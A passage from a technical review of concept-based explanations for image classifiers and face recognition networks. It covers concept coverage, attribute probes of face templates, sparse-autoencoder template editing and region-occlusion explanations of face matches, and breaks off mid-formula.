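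*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used fixed weights and the true yes-or-no labels, and counted an output as explained if a weighted sum of labelled attributes gave the same class as the network. For a network that separated indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) explained 95.7% of the outputs. For a version with 16 scene categories, the labelled attributes explained only 46.2%. A weighted sum of all the network's activations, fitted on the same pictures, reached only 78.0%, so the vocabulary accounts for only part of the shortfall. The attributes explained 99% of the outputs for homes and hotels, but none for seven other categories, including mountains and indoor sports.

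The method did little better on a bird concept bottleneck model trained to decide through the same kind of attributes. The true attributes explained 29.4% of its outputs, against 26.6% for an ordinary network. On average, the ten attributes with the largest weights for a species in the explanation included only two of the model's own top ten. Leakage through the model's soft scores is a likely reason.

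### The pictures, the concepts and the reader

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports three problems with designed vocabularies. A longer list of attributes would improve coverage but wouldn't remove these problems.

The explanation depends on the pictures used to produce it. Few collections have concept labels, so analysts often explain a network using different pictures from those it was trained on. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using labelled pictures from two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" when they used ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" when they used Pascal.

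Methods that look inside the network had the same problem. Network Dissection gave 60 of the 123 units compared very different names depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. It named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned concept vectors for 32 concepts from each collection. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although both sets detected their concepts well within their own collections. The researchers suspect that the results differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures.

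They recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data. Discovered concepts need the same precaution, since a factorisation can only find patterns in the pictures it receives.

The concepts can also be harder to recognise than the class they are meant to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower" and "screen door" assumes that the network can recognise these things. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of an image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high if pictures with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts were comparable. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "screen door" 9.6%. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On birds, the median was 2.3% for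 the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

If a network can't detect screen doors, it can't be using them to recognise bathrooms. But the comparison with scenes may understate how easily some concepts can be learned, because the scene scores come from a network trained specifically to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient, because an easily learned concept may still only occur alongside the class.

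Finally, people can use only a limited number of concepts. In a study with 125 participants, some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in a picture. A program used their answers to calculate scores for four classes. The others saw ten example pictures for each class instead. Participants also guessed which class the model had chosen.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's answer |
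|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The accuracy for the concept explanations comes from choosing the class with the highest score, given the concepts people had marked. The researchers used only pictures for which the correct concept values lead to the model's answer, so any accuracy below 100% is due to people's mistakes about the concepts. All four results are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the advantage over example pictures is small compared with the differences between participants.

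Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed participants how much more of the model's behaviour a longer list of concepts would explain, then asked how many concepts they wanted. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32, but this is a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold, because recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody attempted the task with more than 32. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

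The limit makes it harder to solve the coverage problem by adding attributes. The label-free bottleneck model from an earlier section is already close to that limit, with 25 to 35 concepts per class.

### Are named concepts easier to recognise?

*ConEx* starts with phrases that the language model GPT-4o writes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers. Another model then searches the pictures for each phrase and outlines the matching region. *ConEx* keeps a phrase if it appears in at least 15% of the class's pictures and covers at least a set share of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts. Both stricter and looser limits made the explanations less faithful, probably because the stricter ones removed useful concepts and the looser ones let in noise.

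These concepts are closer to designed than to discovered ones because the phrases are chosen before anyone looks inside the network, although a language model chooses them rather than a person. In a study with 58 people, the researchers compared them with concepts from ACE and MCD, two discovery methods from the last section. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts for the same class. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described the recognisable ones in a word or two.

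| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match chosen | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The last two rows show the cosine similarity between word vectors of the descriptions. Good concepts should score high in the first of these rows, because people agree on what they see, and low in the second, because different concepts look different. The gap between the rows is 0.24 for ConEx but only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD.

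Much of this advantage may come from how a method divides the image, rather than from the names. ConEx draws clean outlines around parts of objects, and so does HU-MCD from the last section, which doesn't start from words. In a separate study, people matched HU-MCD's concepts correctly about as often. The participants also only had to recognise concepts, not work out why the network had made a decision.

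### The case for each side

Designed concepts are useful because people can reuse them and argue about them. Kumar's doctoral thesis, *Describable Visual Attributes for Face Images* (2011), points out that a classifier for "jaw shape" can describe people who were not in its training data. Ten independent yes-or-no attributes can also distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of face, without anyone having to collect examples of each kind. Someone who disagrees with a match can point out that the system wrongly detected glasses in one of the photographs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) similarly finds that human-labelled concepts bring more trust and more precise control, but that the labelling makes them hard to scale.

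Language models reduce the work of labelling but introduce new errors. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that the concepts they list for a class can be incomplete or made up. It first collects descriptions of each class, then has the language model write concepts from those alone. That should reduce invented concepts, but a description of how people recognise a bird may still not match how the network recognises it.

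This possible mismatch is the main argument for learned concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words can't be enough. It proposes new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. It demonstrates this with one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Kim had earlier helped introduce TCAV, which starts from concepts people already have.

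Naming concepts in advance doesn't always make their measurement more accurate, and learned concepts can also be put into words. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), concepts learned without any concept labels matched human-defined attributes better than those of a label-free bottleneck, whose concepts have names from the start. *S²COPE* (2026) trains a model to propose readable concepts from unlabelled images. On eight collections, classifiers using its concepts were on average 7.37 percentage points more accurate than those using the best of four other concept-based methods. The number of learned concepts used can also be adjusted to what people can handle. *AnyBottle* orders its concepts so that the model can decide from the first few on easy inputs and use more on hard ones.

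For decisions about people, it is better to start with designed concepts, because the person affected can check them. The explanation should also state how much of the model's behaviour it fails to reproduce, for the reasons shown by the coverage results. Someone looking for an unknown fault has more reason to start with learned concepts, which can reveal unexpected cues such as the basketball players' jerseys.

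### Adding unnamed variables to named ones

Mixed designs keep a list of named concepts and add unnamed variables to capture what the list misses. In the explanation of photographs A and B, a fourth row labelled "other features" with a contribution of +0.07 would bring the total up to the system's score, but a reader would still not know what those features are.

*ELUDE* first fits named attributes to an existing network's decisions, then adds a few unnamed directions from the network's activations to explain what the attributes miss. If it fitted both at once, the unnamed directions could copy the network's last layer and leave nothing for the attributes to explain. However, when a named attribute and an unnamed feature usually occur together, fitting the attributes first credits the attribute with the effect of both.

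For the 16 scene categories, eight unnamed directions raised the share of explained outputs from 46.2% to more than 75%, close to the limit of 78.0%. For the bird bottleneck, eight directions raised it from 29.4% to more than 80%. Some of the directions were easy to interpret afterwards. One responded most strongly to castle-like buildings, which an analyst could add to the vocabulary. Others stood for particular birds, such as roadrunners, and so hardly explain why the model identified those birds. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against calling a model interpretable just because its unnamed part is small.

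Other designs build the unnamed variables into the model as a side channel, which runs from the image to the decision without passing through the concepts. The hybrid bottleneck models in an earlier section work this way. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the picture, such as its average over the training data. Their score is

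SIS = share of pictures for which the model's answer stays the same.

If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 0.6. Under the bound that Debot and Marra use, the true value is within about 4.3 percentage points of that score with 95% confidence, although their own example gives a margin of only 2 points. The score can be misleading when one answer dominates, because a model that nearly always answers "no" will rarely change its answer, whatever it relies on.

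Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, in some cases even when the concepts contained everything the task required. This can happen when the rule for combining concepts is too simple. For example, if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can separate the cases, so a model with a simple, readable rule has to put the combination into the side channel. Making the rule more readable can therefore increase the model's reliance on side-channel variables that nobody can interpret.

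Debot and Marra reduce this reliance by penalising differences between the model's outputs with and without the side channel. They tested the penalty on a model that predicts whether a person is young from CelebA portraits. Many of the model's largest weights originally belonged to unnamed variables. Adding the penalty moved the large weights to concepts such as "gray hair" and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so most of what the model took from the side channel was evidently unnecessary. A strong penalty reduces accuracy more when the concepts are insufficient for the task.

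*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler method, randomly switching off the whole side channel during training so that the model learns to predict without it. In Debot and Marra's comparison, a version of this method reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

Unnamed variables also interfere with corrections. If a user changes "gray hair" from absent to present, the side channel usually keeps its old content, which may still favour "young". Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by learning how the concepts and the unnamed variables vary together. They model both with a multivariate normal distribution, so a correction to one concept *c* changes the expected value of an unnamed variable *z* to

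μ_z + [cov(*z*, *c*) / var(*c*)] · (*c* − μ_c),

where μ_z and μ_c are the values expected before the correction. If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, raising *c* by 1 raises the expected *z* by 0.6. On several tasks with incomplete concept lists, their model predicted more accurately than the alternatives and still responded well to corrections. A user can then correct the model more effectively, but still has no description of what *z* measures.

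## Which facial features does a face recognition network encode?

Explaining a face match by eyebrows, hair or glasses assumes that the network encodes these features and uses them to compare faces. Training labels normally give only the identity of the person in each photograph, so the network is not taught these features directly.

Three claims about a feature such as glasses are easy to confuse, and each needs its own kind of experiment:

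- Software can read from the template whether the person is wearing glasses.
- Changing the template in a certain way adds glasses to a face reconstructed from it.
- Glasses affect whether two photographs match.

### Training on identity alone

FaceNet, a widely used network from 2015, learned from sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. The loss for each set is

loss = max(0, *d*(same person) − *d*(different people) + *m*),

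where *d* is the distance between two templates and *m* is a required margin. Reducing the loss pulls templates of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. Later networks such as ArcFace and AdaFace use other formulas for the same purpose.

Suppose the templates of two photographs of one woman, with and without glasses, are 0.3 apart, and a stranger's template is 0.9 away. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.2) = 0. Training on these three photographs therefore doesn't bring her two templates any closer together, so they can still differ depending on whether she wears glasses.

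Templates of the same person form loose clusters in practice. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between templates from one version of ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The average distance was 0.29 between photographs of the same person and 1.00 between photographs of different people.

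The loss doesn't determine which people end up near each other, and any arrangement works if the clusters are far enough apart. Yet Leroy and colleagues found that FaceNet and ArcFace largely separate male from female faces. Among 1,965 people from CelebA, they compared distances between people who share an attribute with distances between people who don't. Attributes that rarely change for one person, such as sex, affected these distances more than attributes that often change, such as smiling. This makes sense if the network keeps information that helps it tell people apart.

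A face recognition network may still encode temporary features because they correlate with identity in the training photographs. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, suggest that people in these photographs tend to have favourite accessories, so a hat can help identify its wearer.

### Reading attributes from activations

The earliest evidence came from probes, which are models trained to predict an attribute from a network's activations. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, probed several layers of two recognition networks for identity, age, sex and yaw, the angle by which a head turns to the side. Their measure, expressivity, estimates how much information activations *f* carry about an attribute *a*. A small network *T* learns to give high outputs for true pairs of *f* and *a* and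 low outputs for mismatched pairs:

expressivity = max over *T* of [average of *T*(*f*, *a*) over true pairs − ln(average of e^*T*(*f*, *a*) over mismatched pairs)].

If the activations carry no information about the attribute, the best achievable value is 0.

Identity had the lowest expressivity in the early layers, but its expressivity rose sharply just before the template. The expressivity of yaw fell instead. In one network, it dropped from 1.48 in an intermediate layer to 0.59 in the template, and the template's value fell during training from 1.13 at 25,000 steps to 0.59 at 200,000. The network still encoded yaw, however. Between the last two layers tested, yaw's expressivity halved, but the error of a simple linear prediction of yaw rose only from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees.

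In the templates of both networks, age had the highest expressivity, followed by sex and then yaw. Dhar and colleagues inferred that age is the most important of the three for recognising identity. The measurements don't support that inference, because expressivity measures how well an attribute can be predicted and involves no matching decisions. The researchers also say the figure for age may be too high, because most photographs of each person came from a short period, so age partly stood in for identity, and because another network had estimated the ages from the faces' appearance.

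Diniz and Schwartz looked for attributes in individual neurons. They trained a ResNet-50 six times to recognise identities and probed every convolutional layer for CelebA's 40 attributes. They trained each probe on 2,048 faces, half of which had the attribute. A single neuron was enough to predict sex with 96.2% accuracy, glasses with 96.1% and hats with 96.3%. After they retrained the whole network to predict attributes, accuracy reached 98.2%, 99.5% and 98.9% respectively.

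The result for sex is the most impressive of these, because hats and glasses are so rare in CelebA that always answering "no" would also be right more than 90% of the time. The best neuron was much less accurate for other attributes, reaching 60.3% for an oval face and 54.7% for a necklace. The average over all 40 attributes was 77.4%, compared with 83.1% for the best whole layer.

These neurons are units inside the network, not entries in the template. In the last layers, the eight best neurons usually predicted an attribute much less accurately than the whole layer did, so the information there was probably spread across more neurons. Diniz and Schwartz conclude from the prediction accuracy for hats and glasses that these are relevant to recognition. This is another inference from what can be read from the network to what the network uses.

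In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained one classifier per collection to predict up to 73 attributes at once from the templates, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The table shows some of the CelebA results as balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faces with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attribute | FaceNet template | ArcFace template |
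|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Wavy hair | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

The classifier predicted 39 of the 113 attributes in the two collections with more than 90% accuracy, and another 35 when the researchers kept only the most confident half of its predictions. They were surprised that hair colour, beards and accessories were easier to predict than attributes of the nose or mouth, since a recognition network is supposed to ignore things that change.

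Terhörst and colleagues stress that a low score doesn't prove an attribute is absent, because the classifier may have failed to learn a pattern that exists. A high score can also mislead, since hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick and a classifier for lipstick can therefore score well by detecting sex instead.

Even a perfect probe would not show that an attribute matters to the match. Suppose one of the 512 numbers in a template is 0.1 when the person wears glasses and −0.1 when they don't, and no other number depends on glasses. A probe could detect glasses from this number without error. But the number adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the similarity if both photographs show glasses, and subtracts 0.01 if only one does. The difference of 0.02 could not have changed the result for photographs A and B, whose similarity of 0.62 is far above the threshold of 0.40.

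### Editing the template

Changing the template provides stronger evidence. SCOUT, which Todorov and colleagues introduced in 2026, finds directions in template space that correspond to phrases, then moves templates along them.

1. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each template as a few active features from a large dictionary, learns from about 17 million templates. The dictionary has 8,192 features, of which 32 are active on average.
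2. The analyst describes a concept in words. For "bald", the prompts are "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", with "thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting" as opposites. CLIP scores how well the prompts fit each photograph. The 1,024 photographs with the highest scores become the examples, and the 1,024 with the lowest become the counterexamples.
3. Each feature *n* receives a selectivity score for the concept *c*:
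 *S*ₙ(*c*) = (share of examples that activate *n*) − (share of counterexamples that activate *n*).
4. The ten most selective features go through a second check. Agreement, *A*ₙ(*c*), is the share of the 10,000 photographs with the strongest activation of *n*, one per person, to which CLIP gives a score above ½ for the concept. SCOUT keeps features with an agreement of at least 80%.
5. To edit a template *x*, the analyst adds the feature's dictionary vector *d*, scaled to length one, and rescales the result:
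 *x*′ = (*x* + α*d*) / |*x* + α*d*|.
 The number α sets the strength of the edit.
6. A decoder, which is a network that reconstructs a face from a template, produces pictures from *x* and *x*′. The attribute gain is the rise in CLIP's score for the concept from one picture to the other.

If a feature is active on 900 of the 1,024 bald examples and 80 of the counterexamples, its selectivity is 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80. The agreement check is necessary because a feature for older men in general could also score well on selectivity, even though many of the photographs that activate it most would show men with hair.

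Todorov and colleagues tested SCOUT on four recognition networks. At a strength of 0.4, adding the "bald" feature raised CLIP's score for baldness by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network. For four other concepts, they used two separately trained decoders on one network's templates. Both showed the intended change, though to different degrees, which makes it less likely that the effect was due to one decoder. The evaluation used different prompts from the search, but CLIP did the scoring in both steps, so any mistaken association in CLIP could affect both.

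They also compared SCOUT with StyleCLIP, which edits the photograph and then computes a new template. The table gives each method's highest supported gain and the cosine similarity between the original and edited templates at that gain.

| Concept | SCOUT: gain | SCOUT: similarity | StyleCLIP: gain | StyleCLIP: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Smiling | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
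| Eyeglasses | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| East Asian | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

Todorov and colleagues take this as evidence that SCOUT preserves identity better, which people editing templates need. The gap is harder to interpret as evidence about the network, because the comparison can't show whether StyleCLIP damages the face in ways unrelated to baldness or whether a bald head in a photograph changes the template in more ways than SCOUT's single direction reproduces.

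### What a lossy dictionary leaves unexplained

SCOUT's dictionary can't fully rebuild the templates. The cosine similarity between a template and its reconstruction averages 0.77 to 0.83, depending on the network. In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) had trained much larger dictionaries of 65,536 features. Two of these, with 200 and 400 features active per template, reach a similarity of about 1.00 in Todorov and colleagues' comparison.

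If a template of length one has a cosine of 0.77 with its reconstruction, the reconstruction accounts for at most 0.77² = 59% of the template's squared length. If the leftovers for photographs A and B each made up the other 41%, their dot product could contribute anything from −0.41 to +0.41 to the photographs' similarity of 0.62. A list of SCOUT features could therefore omit the main reason for a match, particularly if the leftovers contain the fine differences that distinguish people who look alike.

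The loss harms SCOUT's edits less because they start from the original template and keep its unexplained part. Todorov and colleagues chose the compact dictionary because they wanted a quick way to search for concepts rather than an exact copy.

FaceMINT's dictionaries keep nearly all the information, but people can name only a small part of it. Rot and colleagues sampled 200 features per dictionary from those active on hundreds to thousands of photographs, and found that relatively few had an obvious meaning. Features active on more than a tenth of the photographs mostly showed no pattern, and some rarely active features responded to a single person.

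The researchers then asked 89 people what the top photographs for some of the named features had in common. Nearly everyone gave the expected answer for infants (98%) and for bald white men (98%), but few did for squinting (25%), red cheeks (19%) or a large forehead (17%).

### Does the match depend on the feature?

Todorov and colleagues measured how often SCOUT's edits made a network reject a genuine pair. They set each network's threshold so that it accepted 1% of impostor pairs. They then added each of the 8,192 features in turn, at a strength of 1, to one template of every pair.

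| Network | Genuine pairs rejected before editing | After, average feature | After, worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| CosFace, transformer | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ArcFace, convolutional | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

They describe the effect as negligible, although the worst feature at least doubled the rejections in every network. The numbers are small mainly because most genuine pairs score far above the threshold. Adding or subtracting a vector of length one at right angles to the template reduces its similarity to the original to 1/√2 = 0.71, even if the vector is meaningless. If the vector is also at right angles to the other photograph's template, a similarity of 0.62 falls to 0.44, which is still a match at a threshold of 0.40.

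The threshold was also lenient. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on removing attributes from templates, notes that deployed systems operate at much lower false match rates. Because the test edits only one template per pair, it can't show whether a shared feature makes strangers match. If two strangers' templates have a similarity of 0.10, adding the same vector to both, at a strength of 1 and at right angles to each, raises the similarity to (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55.

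Editing photographs more directly addresses what matters to users. Rot and colleagues removed or added a feature in 16 photographs per concept (62 for the bindi, a dot worn on the forehead) and compared the edited versions with the originals.

| Edit | Feature's activation before | After | Similarity to the original template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove beard | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Add hair to a bald head | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
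| Remove baseball cap | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Remove glasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Remove bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The drop in activation supports the names given to the features. The edits also change the match score, but the average similarities stay well above the thresholds of 0.20 and 0.25 that Rot and colleagues give for the two networks. Staying above the thresholds is easy in this test because the edited picture is otherwise the same photograph. Two separate photographs of one person start with a lower similarity, so a smaller drop could put them below the threshold.

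Rot and colleagues report that removing a beard changed the number of active features only from 942 to 940, and conclude that the edits barely affected the other features. But the count doesn't measure how strongly those features responded. The template had a length of about 22 and the beard feature had an activation of 1.67. If the feature's dictionary vector has length one, as is usual, switching off that feature alone would leave the template's similarity to the original at 0.997 or higher, so most of the fall to 0.73 must have come from changes in other features. Some of these changes may reflect the missing beard and others the editing itself. Comparing these edits with ones that change as much of the picture but leave the beard alone would help to separate the two effects.

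The match may also depend on the distances between facial parts, which a list of parts leaves out. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and the mouth. In other pictures, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with another person's. In both networks they tested, the changes in spacing altered the templates more than the replacements did. This comparison depends on how large each change was, but the result is a reason to include distances in an explanation as well as features like "thick eyebrows".

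Training experiments give more indirect evidence. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026), networks that learned to predict attributes alongside identity often recognised people better, and combining attributes of the eye region, mouth and nose gave the largest gains. These features can evidently help recognition, but a network trained on identity alone may not use them in the same way. According to the paper, gains from hair attributes may reflect coincidences in the data.

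### Sex, age and ethnicity

Sex has the most consistent evidence, from both the probes and the distances between people. For ethnicity, Terhörst and colleagues' probes for the labels "Asian", "White" and "Black" reached 95% to 97% on FaceNet templates from Labeled Faces in the Wild, but only 63% to 74% on ArcFace templates. They had less training data from this dataset than from CelebA and expect that more would narrow the gap. FaceMINT provides evidence from AdaFace, a network similar to ArcFace. Of the 256 photographs that most strongly activated a feature named "young male Asians", automatic classifiers labelled 250 as Asian, 244 as male and all as under 30. Because this feature combines ethnicity, sex and age, removing it wouldn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

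Age is harder to assess because it changes over a person's life. Leroy and colleagues generated faces in which one attribute changed gradually while identity stayed fixed, and checked whether similar templates moved in similar directions. In all three networks they tested, the movements were most consistent for age and head angle and least consistent for properties such as contrast and lighting. But the researchers scaled every movement to the same length, so the result doesn't show how much ageing lowers a match score.

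These attributes create a privacy problem even if the match doesn't depend on them, because anyone who obtains stored templates can try to infer them. *TEMPER* explains why attributes that belong to the person can't be fully protected. An attacker who already has a labelled template of someone can match a new template to it and copy the label. Removing sex or ethnicity from templates can therefore protect only people for whom the attacker has no labelled template.

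Removing sensitive information also tends to reduce accuracy. *PASS* (2021) found that reducing it in templates slightly worsened verification, and cites similar losses in earlier work on sex. This is the most direct evidence that matching uses information tied to these attributes. It isn't proof, because features such as face shape differ on average between the sexes, and a method that removes information about sex may also remove some of that useful detail.

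## How can a match between two faces be explained in facial features?

Face verification compares two photographs with each other, whereas an image classifier compares each photograph with fixed class weights. The effect of a facial feature on a match therefore depends on both photographs. Thick eyebrows in photo A count towards a match if photo B shows them too, and probably against one if the eyebrows in B are thin. An explanation has to list which features agree and which differ, and give the effect of each on the similarity.

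Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) point out in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that current networks blend every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one vector, the template, so it is hard to tell which attributes contributed to a match. Whether two faces match also depends on a similarity threshold, which operators choose to suit the application. Photographs A and B, with a similarity of 0.62, match at a threshold of 0.40 but not at 0.70. Explaining the similarity instead of the match avoids this dependence on the threshold.

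Forensic face examiners may have to explain their decisions in court, and they already have a vocabulary for doing so. According to *Aligning Characteristic Descriptors with Images for Human-Expert-like Explainability* (Yalavarthi and Ratha, 2024), many follow a feature list from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which has detailed descriptors for 19 components of the face. Connecting such a vocabulary to a network's similarity score is harder.

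### Hiding the same part in both photographs

You can test whether a network uses the eyebrows by hiding them and having it compare the photographs again. In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method that needs only the network's scores.

1. Landmark software divides each photograph into 13 regions, including the eyes, the cheeks and the background.
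2. The method blacks out one region in both photographs, computes new templates and records the new similarity.
3. The change is Δ = (original similarity) − (similarity with the region hidden). A positive Δ means that the region made the photographs more similar, and a negative Δ means that it made them less similar.
4. Hiding a large region usually changes the score more, so the method multiplies Δ by a weight that shrinks with the region's size:
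 weight of region *n* = [1/(*a*ₙ*b*ₙ)] / Σᵢ [1/(*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)],
 where *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ are the shares of photos A and B that the region covers.
5. A map shows regions with positive contributions in orange and those with negative ones in purple.

Here is the calculation for photographs A and B, with three regions and invented figures.

| Region hidden in both | New similarity | Δ | Share of each photo | Weight | Contribution |
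|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 0.55 | +0.07 | 2% | 0.798 | +0.056 |
| Eyes, with the glasses in A | 0.66 | −0.04 | 4% | 0.200 | −0.008 |
| Background, including hair | 0.53 | +0.09 | 40% | 0.002 | +0.0002 |

Hiding the background and hair changed the similarity most, but this region's weighted contribution is very small because the formula divides by the region's size once for each photograph. A region twice as large in both photographs therefore gets a quarter of the weight. The weighted figures are closer to an effect per unit of area than to a region's whole effect on the match. The Δ column is a better guide to what decided the match.

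The method's main strength is that its numbers come from the network that made the decision. The labels, however, come from the people who drew the regions, and they name parts of the face rather than properties, so a positive result for the eyebrow region doesn't show whether thickness, colour or shape mattered. The result for the eye region is also ambiguous, because hiding the region removes both the eyes and the glasses. The eyes may have raised the similarity by 0.06 while the glasses lowered it by 0.10. Editing out only the glasses would separate the two effects. Adding the same black patch to both photographs could also make them look more alike, which would lower every Δ.

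Hiding one region at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If both eyes carry the same information, hiding one has little effect. The method therefore also hides regions cumulatively, adding the one with the largest effect at each step, and averages the two resulting maps.

Doh and colleagues tried this on portraits from CelebA with two versions of FaceNet. They first ranked the regions by their general effect on the templates of 200 portraits and kept the top eight. The background ranked first for both versions. The regions include no separate area for hair or ears, so any hair or ears left after cropping count as background, and "background" in an explanation may therefore refer to hair.

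To check the maps, the researchers pasted part of one photograph over the same part of the other. Most regions that had been marked as different were then marked as similar, and the overall score rose. But some untouched regions, including an eye and a cheek, also changed colour on the maps. This may be partly because some patches overlapped neighbouring regions, but the researchers also suggest that the network processes a face as a whole, so changing the mouth can alter how it represents the eyes. If so, a list of separate regions can only approximate what the network does. The method also needs two frontal photographs, because hiding "the left cheek" means little when one face is in profile.

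The colours also need careful reading because the method scales the positive contributions to add up to 1 and the negative ones to add up to −1. A pair with one trivial difference therefore gets as much purple in total as a pair with large differences.

### Finer regions and a survey of users

Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, extended the method with two more sets of regions, the finest of which has 30. They also changed the calculation to multiply each Δ by the region's rank by importance to the network's general behaviour, so with 30 regions the most important gets a factor of 30 and the least important a factor of 1. Two regions with the same effect on a particular match can then differ thirtyfold in the explanation. This mixes a global explanation with a local one, and a reader can't tell from the result which regions mattered for the pair in question.

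The contributions also don't add up to the similarity score. In a published example with a similarity of 64%, the ten listed contributions range from −0.0041 for the area under the right eye to +0.0010 for the right side of the nose, and sum to −0.0095. A reader can use them to rank the regions, but not to recompute the score.

The researchers ran a basic test of the general ranking on 350 pairs of photographs, hiding regions in order of importance and measuring how much the similarity changed. All three ranking methods they compared did better than a random order at some point, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding regions, did best.

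They then surveyed 61 people. 78% preferred the named regions to a conventional LIME heatmap, and 12% preferred the heatmap. Among people with a technical background, 90% preferred the named regions, compared with 71% of the others. Half of the participants liked the finest set of regions best. However, one participant wrote, "I cannot understand how you got the 64% value", which is a fair objection because the numbers given don't produce that value.

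The survey measured preference and didn't test understanding, since no participant had to use an explanation to predict a decision or find an error. The researchers recruited participants through an author's Instagram account, Reddit and university mailing lists, and acknowledge that some may have resembled the authors in age and background. One participant who preferred the heatmap didn't want human-friendly terms if they were less accurate about what the system was doing. The survey couldn't rule out that the terms were less accurate.

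### A network that has to use examiners' descriptors

Yalavarthi and Ratha avoid the gap between score and explanation by building a concept bottleneck for faces that uses 120 descriptors from the FISWG list.

1. CLIP's text encoder turns each descriptor into a vector, and its image encoder does the same for the photograph. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is the descriptor's score.
2. Descriptors of the same component, such as the eyebrows, compete with each other. A softmax replaces each score *s* by e^*s* divided by the sum of these terms over the component, which gives shares that add up to 1. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.
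3. A learned matrix *W* turns the 120 shares into a template.
4. The system compares two templates by cosine similarity, as usual.

The words therefore belong to the model that decides. But the model doesn't compare eyebrows with eyebrows and noses with noses. If *p* and *q* are the lists of shares for the two photographs, the dot product of their templates is

Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ,

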